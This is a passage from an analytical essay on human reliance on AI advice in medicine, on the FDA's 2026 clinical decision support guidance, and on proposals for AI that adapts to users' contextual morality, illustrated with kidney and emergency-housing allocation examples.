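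The most useful finding concerns who was better to begin with. If people were more accurate than the AI system, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI system was more accurate, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. The same team of researchers had tested several tasks with the same interface, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
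| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule AI advice. If so, as AI systems improve, fewer users will be good enough at the task to correct them.

This isn't a sufficient reason to remove the person. The law may require one, and accuracy on the researchers' task leaves out much of what a hospital cares about, such as who answers for a mistake. The experiments' results also varied widely. But the meta-analysis undermines the common assumption that adding a person to a good system makes its decisions more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more research on dividing up the work, so that the AI system does only the parts it does better. Only three of the experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI system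 in advance.

### Language models and doctors

Language models can explain their advice in fluent prose, which might make that advice easier to check or merely more persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low.

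*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations. The explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be chance. Overall, people made more appropriate decisions about whether to follow or override the advice, but there was no evidence that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, and they may simply have followed advice more often.

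The value of that depends on how often the advice is right. If it is right in 80 of 100 cases, the two differences would add 3.8 good decisions and remove about 0.5. If it is right in only 30, like the sepsis alarms, they would add 1.4 and remove 1.6.

Trials with doctors have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those using only conventional resources, which wasn't a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and other recent work suggests that training doctors to use AI may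 increase the benefit.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

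The step-by-step format raised accuracy the most, by 12.2 percentage points over no help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points over the single diagnosis. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy over no help. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures only partly support that conclusion. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw explanations also got slightly better advice. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. But when the analysis included only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. This comparison left out many of the cases where the model's help made the most difference,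 so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the step-by-step advice in 30.4% of cases and the single diagnosis in 30.6%. The comparison is rough because the model made its errors on different cases in each format, but the step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have made wrong advice easier to reject.

The ranked list did worse. When its first diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 80% if it was wrong. The top diagnosis may have had too much influence, even though a list ought to encourage doctors to consider alternatives.

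All these doctors worked on test cases, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But similar notes can't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

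Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, argue that tests of a model alone can't reveal harms that arise in use, including over-reliance. A model that produces falsehoods may do little damage if people consistently reject them, so a more accurate model whose falsehoods people sometimes accept may do more. The GPT-4 results also come from an old model. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on such cases, but a hospital still has to find out how its doctors respond to the mistakes that remain.

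### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software to regulate based partly on whether users can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets that law. The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

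According to the FDA, software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
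4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how it works and how well it performed in clinical studies. The FDA also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. It warns against overloading professionals with information and advises putting what matters most for the decision first.

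Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it normally remains a medical device and has to meet the rules for devices. The FDA lists a sepsis alarm as an example, because the alarm gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The agency reasons that when time is short, people are more likely to follow automated advice without considering other information. A program that judges from a photograph whether a mole is malignant also remains a device, because it analyses an image.

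The main relaxation in 2026 is for software that makes only one recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. One of its examples is software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The National Law Review points out that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge that only one option is appropriate.

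The revision also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged, and that it still hasn't defined "time-critical". The antibiotic tool might fall outside the device rules when a doctor uses it for a mild infection in an outpatient clinic, but probably not when a patient may have sepsis, because that decision is more urgent.

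### Does the chance to review lead to justified reliance?

The FDA is right that a doctor can't properly check advice without knowing what it is based on. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could correct some faulty scores partly because they could open the original records. The FDA is also right to treat urgent decisions differently.

But professionals who can review the basis for advice don't always rely on their own judgement. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the mammogram in front of them and still followed many wrong suggestions. In the meal experiment, participants could see that the AI system's list of ingredients left out the one highest in carbohydrates, but most of those who got an immediate explanation accepted the system's choice anyway. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance and have sometimes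 reduced it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits, and that people often can't tell right advice from wrong.

Spitzer's results also cast doubt on the third criterion. The FDA accepts a prioritised list of options as support for a professional's judgement, but radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis most often when they were given a ranked list. The FDA would regulate Spitzer's system anyway, because it analyses scans. A similar list based on written records might escape regulation, and doctors may not treat it any more critically.

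The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible. Developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets it, but the FDA doesn't set a minimum for how often professionals must reject wrong advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't set one either.

Before buying a diagnostic tool, a hospital could set a requirement based on the two measures of reliance. It could ask 20 doctors to judge past cases without the tool, then show them its advice and record their final answers. The hospital might require doctors to switch to the tool's answer in at least 80% of the cases where they were wrong and the tool was right, and to keep their own answer in at least 80% of the cases where they were right and the tool was wrong. Nurses could take the same test for sepsis alerts, using old records.

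The test needs many cases in which the software's advice is wrong. If a doctor sticks to their own answer in 4 out of 10 such cases, the true rate could be from 12% to 74%. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. The hospital would therefore have to include more errors than the software normally makes, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but seeing so many errors may make doctors unusually suspicious. After installing the tool, the hospital should check a sample of real decisions to see whether doctors are as careful when most of the advice is right.

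## Moral judgement that changes with context

A hospital can test whether doctors rely on advice sensibly because somebody eventually learns whether the patient had an infection. Some decisions can't be checked against a fact like this. When two patients need the same donated kidney, a laboratory can measure how well it matches each of them, but no measurement can determine whether a mother of two should come before a man who has waited four years longer. Designers of a tool that ranks these patients have to build a moral standard into it.

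Designers usually treat that standard as fixed, although, as van Berkel and colleagues object, people's moral convictions change with their circumstances.

### What van Berkel and colleagues propose

Van Berkel and colleagues use "morality" descriptively, to mean the codes of conduct that a society puts forward or a person accepts for their own behaviour. Contextual morality is therefore whatever a person or group believes is right in particular circumstances, even if the belief is cruel or foolish.

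Researchers in AI ethics commonly assess systems for fairness (decisions free of discrimination and bias), accountability (somebody accepts responsibility for the decisions) and transparency (openness about the data and how the model works). Van Berkel and colleagues propose adding context, which changes the usual abbreviation from FAT to FACT. They argue that people may consider a system fair in one context and unfair in another, so an assessment has to state the circumstances it applies to.

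The claim that moral judgement changes with context is sensible and fairly modest. A sepsis score that needs a blood count may be fair on a ward where every patient has one by breakfast, but not in an emergency department where some patients wait hours for the test.

More ambitiously, Van Berkel and colleagues propose that software in use should adapt to its user's current morality, within set limits. Their examples are consumer products. A television service might hold back programmes with nudity when the viewer has guests. A phone might tailor its suggested replies to the time of day, the user's state of mind and their relationship with the recipient. Neither product allocates anything to a third person, as a kidney allocation tool would.

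### Three separate claims

The case for adaptive systems combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Judgements vary:** people judge the same act differently when circumstances change.
- **What is right varies:** the same act can be right in some circumstances and wrong in others.
- **Systems should adapt:** software should follow its user's moral judgement as it stands at that moment.

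Most people would accept that lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding is different from lying to a customer about a used car. What is right would depend on such circumstances even if everyone's judgement were steady. People's judgements might also change with their mood even if moral rules had no exceptions, and then some of those judgements would be mistakes. Neither possibility is a reason for designers to make software follow those changes in judgement.

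Moral judgements can change with the circumstances of the case, such as whether a dying patient asked for euthanasia, or with those of the person judging it, who may be tired, drunk or in company. The distinction matters because facts about the case can be good reasons for a different decision, but a doctor's tiredness isn't a reason to give a kidney to someone else. Van Berkel and colleagues use "context" for both kinds, but their adaptive system responds mainly to the user's circumstances.

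Contextual morality differs from moral relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of some person or society. A utilitarian, for example, judges every act by whether it has the best consequences, and still reaches different answers in different circumstances. Van Berkel and colleagues write mainly from a utilitarian perspective, and their definition of contextual morality describes only what people believe.

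The Moral Machine experiment was an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The preference for saving younger people was strongest in a "Southern" group of countries and much weaker in an "Eastern" one. A relativist could say that each group is right by its own standards, while someone who rejects relativism can accept the same data and conclude that at least one group is mistaken. The definition of contextual morality doesn't favour either view. Adaptive software is closer to relativism in practice, since it treats any current conviction within its range as good enough to act on.

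The idea also differs from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. She argues that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. For example, patients expect their doctor to discuss a test result with a specialist, but not with their employer. "Context" here means a social setting, such as health care, whose norms apply to everyone in it. If a nurse feels relaxed about gossip after a party, her contextual morality has changed, but she is still bound by the same norms for handling patients' records. A designer can write those norms into a requirement before release, which isn't possible with a user's passing mood.

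### An experiment with two fables

Van Berkel and colleagues tried to shift people's moral standards with a short story. According to narrative transportation theory, people who become absorbed in a story adjust their attitudes to fit it. The researchers recruited native English speakers online and split them into three groups. One group read Aesop's fable of the lion and the mouse, in which an act of mercy is repaid. Another read the wolf and the lamb, in which the wolf makes excuses for killing the lamb. A control group read nothing. All participants then completed the 20-item Moral Identity Questionnaire, which is scored from 20 to 120.

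| Condition | Took part | Analysed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive fable (lion and mouse) | 21 | 20 | 98.4 |
| Negative fable (wolf and lamb) | 20 | 18 | 95.9 |
| No fable | 21 | 21 | 99.7 |

Van Berkel and colleagues found no evidence that the fables affected the scores. They don't report a statistical test comparing the three conditions, but the largest gap between them is 3.8 points, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 12.5. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because the true gap would have to be around 11 points for it to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

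The researchers suggest that the fables were too mild, or that readers resisted such an obvious moral lesson. The choice of questionnaire may matter more, because it measures how important moral integrity and being a moral person are to someone, which could stay the same while their judgement of a particular act changes. Someone who has just read about the wolf might judge the next bully more harshly and still describe their own integrity as before.

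The reported number of participants is also inconsistent. The abstract gives 82 in both the accepted manuscript and the published article, but the manuscript's text twice gives 62. The three groups add up to 62, and excluding three people who failed a question about the story leaves the 59 in the analysis, so 82 is probably an error.

The researchers also asked participants directly whether context changes their moral values. Twenty-nine said yes, 26 said no and nobody was unsure, which leaves four of the 59 unaccounted for. People may be wrong about themselves, so a better test is to ask them the same moral question on different days.

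### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose who in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half the questions.

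When one patient had a clearly better claim, participants made the same choice about 99% of the time. They were less consistent about pairs like this one from the larger study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

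Participants chose A 53% of the time. On average, each person made their own usual choice 86% of the time. If asked on two occasions, about one in five of these people would give different answers. For controversial pairs in general, people departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time according to Boerstler and colleagues' abstract, and 10% to 15% according to their discussion. In the larger study, only 5 of the 52 people answered each of the six repeated pairs the same way every time.

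Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

The changes were most common in close calls. To measure how close a call was, the researchers estimated the weight each participant gave to each feature, using this model:

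ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum of [weight × (A's value − B's value)]

A sum near zero means that the person gives the two patients about equal priority. These close calls reveal the most about how someone trades one consideration against another, but they also produce the least stable answers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to teach software a person's moral standard.

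Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Models of an imaginary person who always followed the same rules agreed on 89%, so the method itself accounts for some of the disagreement.

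Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, surveyed 404 people in three to five sessions with similar questions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some seemed to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important, while others seemed to use many features throughout but keep changing the weights.

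These patterns are hard to interpret. Someone who starts with eight considerations and ends with two may have worked out what matters, or may be tired of the survey. Keswani and colleagues think software should follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by fatigue, but the two look the same in a record of choices. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

The instability also limits how well software can predict a person's choices. When the researchers trained a model for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Errors for the least stable group also tended to increase with time since training.

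Both surveys asked members of the public about imaginary patients over a few weeks at most. Doctors who make such decisions regularly might judge more consistently, and anyone's judgements might change more over several years. But the surveys are much better evidence than the fable experiment that moral judgements vary, at least in hard cases.

### When the details of the case change

The repeated surveys kept the patients the same. Other researchers have studied how people respond to different details, and why.

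In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. While explaining their reasoning, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, but then treated it as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. This kind of change looks more like reflection than noise. Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information might change them.

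The weight people gave to one feature often depended on the other features. One participant cared more about waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways. Another thought that losing a parent was so terrible for a child that it made no difference whether a patient had one child or two. The weighted sum above can't represent either view, because it gives each feature a constant weight and counts every additional child equally.

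Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted people to use it cautiously and oversee it closely. One welcomed letting a computer do "the cold math" and not feeling guilty about the result. But a person who feels relieved of the decision may also check it less carefully.

In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues present COMETH, a system that learns how circumstances change people's view of an act. They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants judged about 50 scenarios, choosing whether to blame the person, support them or remain neutral.

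COMETH groups scenarios about the same act if they produced a similar spread of judgements. For example, when a farmer shot a stranger who was walking towards his barn at night, 18% of participants blamed him, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. COMETH compares this spread (*p*) with the average for each existing group (*q*):

difference = sum over the three answers of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

The closest group had averages of 8%, 33% and 59%, which gives a difference of about 0.06. This is below the threshold of 0.12, so the scenario joined that group. Had it been above the threshold, COMETH would have started a new group. A language model then lists features that scenarios in a group share, such as "explicit consent" in cases of euthanasia, and COMETH learns how strongly each feature predicts that a scenario belongs to the group.

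COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgement in about 60% of scenarios. The same three language models matched it in about 30% when Morlat and colleagues asked them directly for a judgement. This comparison is weak because random guessing among three answers would score about 33%, and one of the models scored from 41% to 64% depending on the wording of the prompt. The measure also ignores people outside the majority, such as the 41% who didn't support the farmer.

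COMETH can show which features led to a prediction, which should make its mistakes easier to find. In the farmer's case, the listed features include "armed attacker", although the scenario doesn't mention a weapon. A user who saw only the features might think the prediction was better supported than it was.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared people with 22 language models. To build their collection, *Contextual MoralChoice*, they started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They rewrote these in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family".

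The added details made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, personal relationships had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). Most models responded more strongly to the benefits.

A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change its answers when people changed theirs. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the originals, while OpenHermes, a model that anyone can download, agreed on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely for two of the three kinds of detail. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a good reason to test any model on varied cases as well as fixed ones.

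Sauter and Schirmer also made one small model more or less sensitive to such details by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. This lowered its scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. They suggest that a legal tool might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more, but they leave open whether such sensitivity is desirable at all.

### Should software follow its user?

The argument for adaptation can be set out in three steps:

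1. People's moral judgements change with their circumstances.
2. Software with a fixed standard will therefore sometimes conflict with its user's judgement.
3. When that happens, the software should move towards the user's judgement.

The repeated surveys support the premise that judgements change, but many of the examples from van Berkel's participants are about behaviour. People can give in to pressure from friends and still believe that they are doing wrong. One student felt morally secure in class but would "throw moral values out the window" with friends. Another participant said that people can "just go with the group" without acting on its values when alone. A third said that when others were watching them pass a homeless person, they checked their wallet for change even if they knew it was empty, and suspected that this was more performance than altruism.

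One participant said that values should stay fixed over the short term, even if people express them differently in different contexts. But the same person expected software to learn their values from how they used it. Such software would pick up behaviour that varies with context, and could easily confuse it with their values.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of six language models on 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The prompts varied the seriousness of the crime and how close the witness was to the offender. The models nearly always answered that it was right to report the crime, but they answered less often that people do report it, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what was right. These results are evidence about the models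 and not about people, but they show that a designer has to choose what "the user's morality" refers to. The designer could train software on what people do, which might teach it to protect a friend, or on what people think is right, which might teach it to report the friend.

The best part of the argument is its premise that a fixed standard will conflict with some users, which is hard to deny. Someone's morals always influence the standard, so keeping it fixed doesn't make it neutral. Van Berkel and colleagues point out that many training labels come from young, liberal-leaning American crowdworkers, while the resulting software is used around the world.

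But many of these conflicts are predictable. One participant went "by the book" as a supervisor at work and was more relaxed with family at home. A designer can handle this with separate work and home settings that the user can see and choose. Cultural differences also change slowly enough for a team to study them before release. The software doesn't have to guess the user's state of mind from moment to moment in either case.

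The weakest premise is that software should adapt to the user. One participant wrote that after "a glass or two of wine" it was easier to make a decision that "would feel wrong otherwise". Software that adapted to this person's judgement after the wine would help them do something that goes against their sober judgement, which they trust more.

The television example is different because the viewer would probably still approve of the change after the guests had left. A reasonable test is therefore whether users would endorse the adaptation on reflection, once they have left the situation that prompted it. Van Berkel and colleagues don't require adaptations to pass this test.

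Even that test isn't enough when the decision affects someone else. Sauter and Schirmer's survey found that people are more willing to break rules for those close to them. If a member of a kidney committee discovers that a candidate is their brother, their judgement may well change, and they may stand by the new judgement on reflection. The committee should still ask them to leave the room. Boerstler and colleagues make a related point about close calls, where the choice matters to the patients even if the person deciding is indifferent between them.

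Another participant said they would rely on technology more if it matched their "personal, contextual morality". Designing for this might increase sales, but users who always get advice that suits their current mood lose a chance to notice that their judgement has slipped.

Software could use the same information to warn people instead. Van Berkel and colleagues mention a proposal by the ethicists Savulescu and Maslen for AI that monitors influences on a person's moral decisions and alerts them to possible biases. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest showing people inconsistencies in their answers to repeated cases. A kidney tool might display the message, "Last week you gave more weight to waiting time in a similar case." The doctor can then explain the change or reconsider, and the software doesn't have to determine which judgement was the real one.

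### What the "predefined bandwidth" leaves open

Van Berkel and colleagues include one safeguard, which is that the system may adapt only within "a predefined bandwidth of solutions". Presumably it could never recommend anything outside those limits, whatever the user felt at the time. The researchers don't explain what the limits apply to, who sets them or what happens when a user's judgement falls outside them.

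Suppose, with invented figures, that a kidney tool scores patients out of 10 for expected benefit and for time spent waiting. It gives benefit a weight of *w* and waiting time a weight of 1 − *w*. Patient A scores 8 for benefit and 3 for waiting, and patient B scores 5 and 7. Their totals are:

A = 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*

B = 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 2*w*

The hospital lets the tool adapt *w* to the doctor's current judgement, but only between 0.4 and 0.7.

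| Weight on benefit | Patient A | Patient B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.2 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | B |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | A |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | A |

All of these weights are within the limits, but A gets the kidney only if *w* is above about 0.57. The outcome could therefore depend on which doctor is on duty or what kind of day they have had, which would also make the tool's decisions harder to keep consistent and audit. If the hospital narrowed the range to between 0.6 and 0.7, A would always get the kidney, but then the hospital would have made the moral choice itself and the adaptation would have no effect on these two patients.

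Van Berkel's participants disagreed about who should set the standards. They suggested a varied panel of scientists, the local community, a referendum, and people such as volunteers, teachers, police officers and nurses. One wanted to exclude the owners of technology companies. None of these options would necessarily include the patients on the waiting list, whom a badly chosen range would harm most.

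The system also needs a rule for users whose judgement falls outside the limits. It could withhold advice, use the nearest permitted weight or alert the user to the conflict. Using the nearest weight without telling the user would be the worst choice, because doctors might believe the ranking reflected their own judgement when the software had partly overridden it.

Finally, the system has to detect the user's context. Van Berkel and colleagues suggest starting with factors that psychologists have already linked to moral judgement, such as cultural background and whether a person is alone. They acknowledge that researchers haven't yet explored how to capture and model these factors in AI systems. For example, a phone may be able to detect that its owner is in a bar, but not whether they are drinking or driving their friends home.

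For decisions about other people, limiting how the result can change would be safer than limiting the weights. A hospital could require that the user's mood, tiredness or the people around them never change the order of the patients. The tool could still adapt its presentation, for example by giving a tired doctor a shorter summary or suggesting that a colleague look at a close call.

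## How the two accounts compare on reliability, safety and trustworthiness

Shneiderman expects human-centred methods to produce reliable, safe and trustworthy designs. Van Berkel and colleagues' account has consequences for all three goals, though it isn't organised around them.

| | Human-centred guidelines | Contextual morality |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable behaviour that the team has tested | Behaviour that shifts with the user's situation |
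| Safety | Limits on the system, reports of failures, regular review | Concern for people whom a single fixed rule doesn't fit |
| Trustworthiness | Independent oversight | Fit with the user's own values |

The two accounts are closer than they look in the table. Microsoft's guidelines already include matching social norms and avoiding reinforcing social biases, which nobody can do without studying the setting. Shneiderman wants teams to test for bias and collect separate data for each context of use. That would address one of van Berkel and colleagues' complaints, that data from one population end up guiding software used worldwide. They cite a finding that image classifiers recognised bridegrooms from Australia and the United States more consistently than bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan. Under either account, this would count as a fault, and designers would look for better data.

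The two accounts disagree about how a system should change once it is running. Under the guidelines, people decide on changes, test them and announce them. Van Berkel and colleagues want the system itself to adjust to its user.

### One flat and two households

Suppose a town has one emergency flat free tonight and a tool that ranks the applicants. The council has approved a rule that gives up to 50 points for danger to life or health, 15 for each child, and 1 for every night without shelter. (A real council would also have to follow housing law.) At 9 a.m. two households are well ahead of the others.

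| | Danger | Children | Nights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother with two children, sleeping in a car | 20 | 30 | 3 | 53 |
| Man of 58 with a heart condition, sleeping outdoors | 35 | 0 | 25 | 60 |

Two caseworkers, Ruth and Karim, open the same file. Ruth thinks children should come first, while Karim thinks the flat should go to whoever is most likely to die without it. Under the fixed rule, both see the man at the top.

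A tool that adapted to its user might give Ruth 25 points per child, which would raise the mother's total to 73. The mother comes first whenever a child counts for more than 18.5 points, so the result would depend on which caseworker handled the file. If the office assigns files at random, each household has an even chance of coming first, for a reason unrelated to either household.

Ruth and Karim would both stand by their views on reflection, so requiring the user's considered approval wouldn't remove the problem.

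### Reliability: which changes may alter the ranking

A reliable system performs as specified, and a specification can include conditions. The tool can therefore be reliable even if the ranking changes several times a day.

| Time | What has changed | Mother | Man | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | | 53 | 60 | Man |
| Noon | Police confirm that a violent ex-partner has found the car, so the mother's danger score rises to 40 | 73 | 60 | Mother |
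| 5 p.m. | A frost warning triggers the council's cold-weather rule, and nights without shelter count double | 76 | 85 | Man |
| 6 p.m. | Ruth takes over the file, upset by a call about another family | 76 | 85 | Man |

The change at noon is legitimate because the facts about an applicant have changed. The change at 5 p.m. is also legitimate if the council approved the cold-weather rule beforehand and the tool applies it to everyone. The order must not depend on Ruth's distress at 6 p.m. or on who is with her, whether that is the mother's children in the waiting room or a colleague who blames rough sleepers for their situation.

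It is less obvious whether the tool should consider a caseworker's role. Van Berkel and colleagues cite research showing that people's moral judgements shift with the professional identity they assume, such as manager or engineer. Ruth, for example, may worry more about the budget when she covers for her manager. If managers have different duties in such cases, the council can write that into the rule. Otherwise the tool should ignore the caseworker's role.

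*A Conceptual Model for Context Awareness in Ethical Data Management* (Quintarelli, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) shows how designers might set out such conditions in advance. One diagram lists the possible contexts and another lists ethical requirements such as privacy and fairness. In the paper's example, a company wants to promote some of its clerks to manager. The designers extract the records relevant to promotion, compare the sizes of different groups in them, and choose a requirement. "Equality" means ranking the clerks by performance, while "equity" means first correcting imbalances in the data, for instance between men and women, and then ranking them the same way.

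"Context" here means the decision the company is making, which a reviewer can look up, not somebody's state of mind. Choosing between equality and equity is still a political matter. For the flat, the choice belongs to the council, and the software team shouldn't make it by default.

Conditions written in advance are also much easier to test. Four on/off policy conditions give 16 versions of the rule, and a team can check all of them. Adding five levels of mood and three kinds of company would raise the number to 240, and the tool would still have to detect the mood correctly.

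### Who must be able to see a change

| What changes | May it alter the ranking? | Who must be able to see that it did? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an applicant | Yes, with evidence | The caseworker, a supervisor and that applicant |
| Approved policy | Yes, for everyone, from a stated time | Anyone, including the public |
| The caseworker's moral view | Only through a signed override with reasons | A supervisor, an outside reviewer and the households affected |
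| The caseworker's mood or company | No | An auditor, who must be able to confirm that it had no effect |

The man has a right to know why he lost his place at noon, but he shouldn't be able to read the mother's file, because the next person to ask might be her ex-partner. It would be enough to tell the man that another household's danger score had risen and that a supervisor had checked the evidence.

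Publishing the points also has a drawback, because applicants may learn to describe their situation in whatever terms score best. Van Berkel and colleagues mention research on the review site Yelp, where some users who learned how the algorithm worked began to write reviews to suit it. It seems better to check the evidence than to hide the rule, because people can't challenge a rule they have never seen.

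The auditor can check for effects of mood or company by rerunning a day's files under a different caseworker's account, with the same facts and policy. The order should not change.

The log of overrides is a proper way for the caseworkers' moral views to influence the system. If Ruth overrides the ranking in favour of families in 9 cases out of 30 and Karim does so in 1 out of 30, the supervisor knows that they disagree, and the council can reconsider whether a child should count for 15 points. The system adapts slowly this way, but the people who change the rule are accountable for it.

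### Safety: people whom the rule doesn't fit

On safety, van Berkel and colleagues make the stronger case about what can go wrong. A woman who is afraid to sleep outdoors might spend her nights on buses, and the office might then record that she has had no nights without shelter. When one of the mother's children turns 18, the household immediately loses 15 points, although it needs the flat just as much. Van Berkel and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that weights adults and minors differently, so its path could depend on whether a pedestrian is 17 or 18.

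Limits, reports and reviews won't necessarily catch these failures, because an applicant who scores too low may simply go away.

But adapting the tool to the caseworker is a poor remedy, because the rule fails the applicant. Ruth's concern for children doesn't help the woman on the bus. Karim might want to help her, but he would first have to find out about her.

Van Berkel and colleagues also recommend developing systems in close cooperation with the people they affect, which is far more useful. The participant who wanted the local community to set the moral standards included homeless people among those who should take part. Somebody who had spent a winter on night buses could have told the council to count those nights. The guidelines' methods can then help to find the cases that everybody missed. Caseworkers could have a way to report that the rule doesn't fit an applicant, and a review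 board could check those reports and a random sample of refusals each month.

### Trustworthiness: whose values should the tool fit?

Not everyone wants software that fits its user. In the study by van Berkel and colleagues, one participant wanted a system to learn from their own use of it, because it would feel "improper" to force their morals on anyone else. Another wanted phones to follow common "British values", and said that people who disagreed could accept this or find somewhere else.

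The first position makes sense for a phone, but in the housing office it defeats its own purpose, because using a tool that fits Ruth imposes her morals on the man outside. The second position treats applicants alike, but someone who needs a bed tonight can't go somewhere else.

Independent oversight protects applicants better, because an auditor can establish whether the council followed its own rule. But the auditor can't establish that 15 points per child is the right number, and a council could apply a cruel rule consistently. So it also matters whether the rule fits the values of the town, including its applicants, and the council has to be open to challenge from them. Ruth would probably trust the adapted tool more than the fixed one, though the man would have good reason to trust it less.

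### The case for software that gives moral advice

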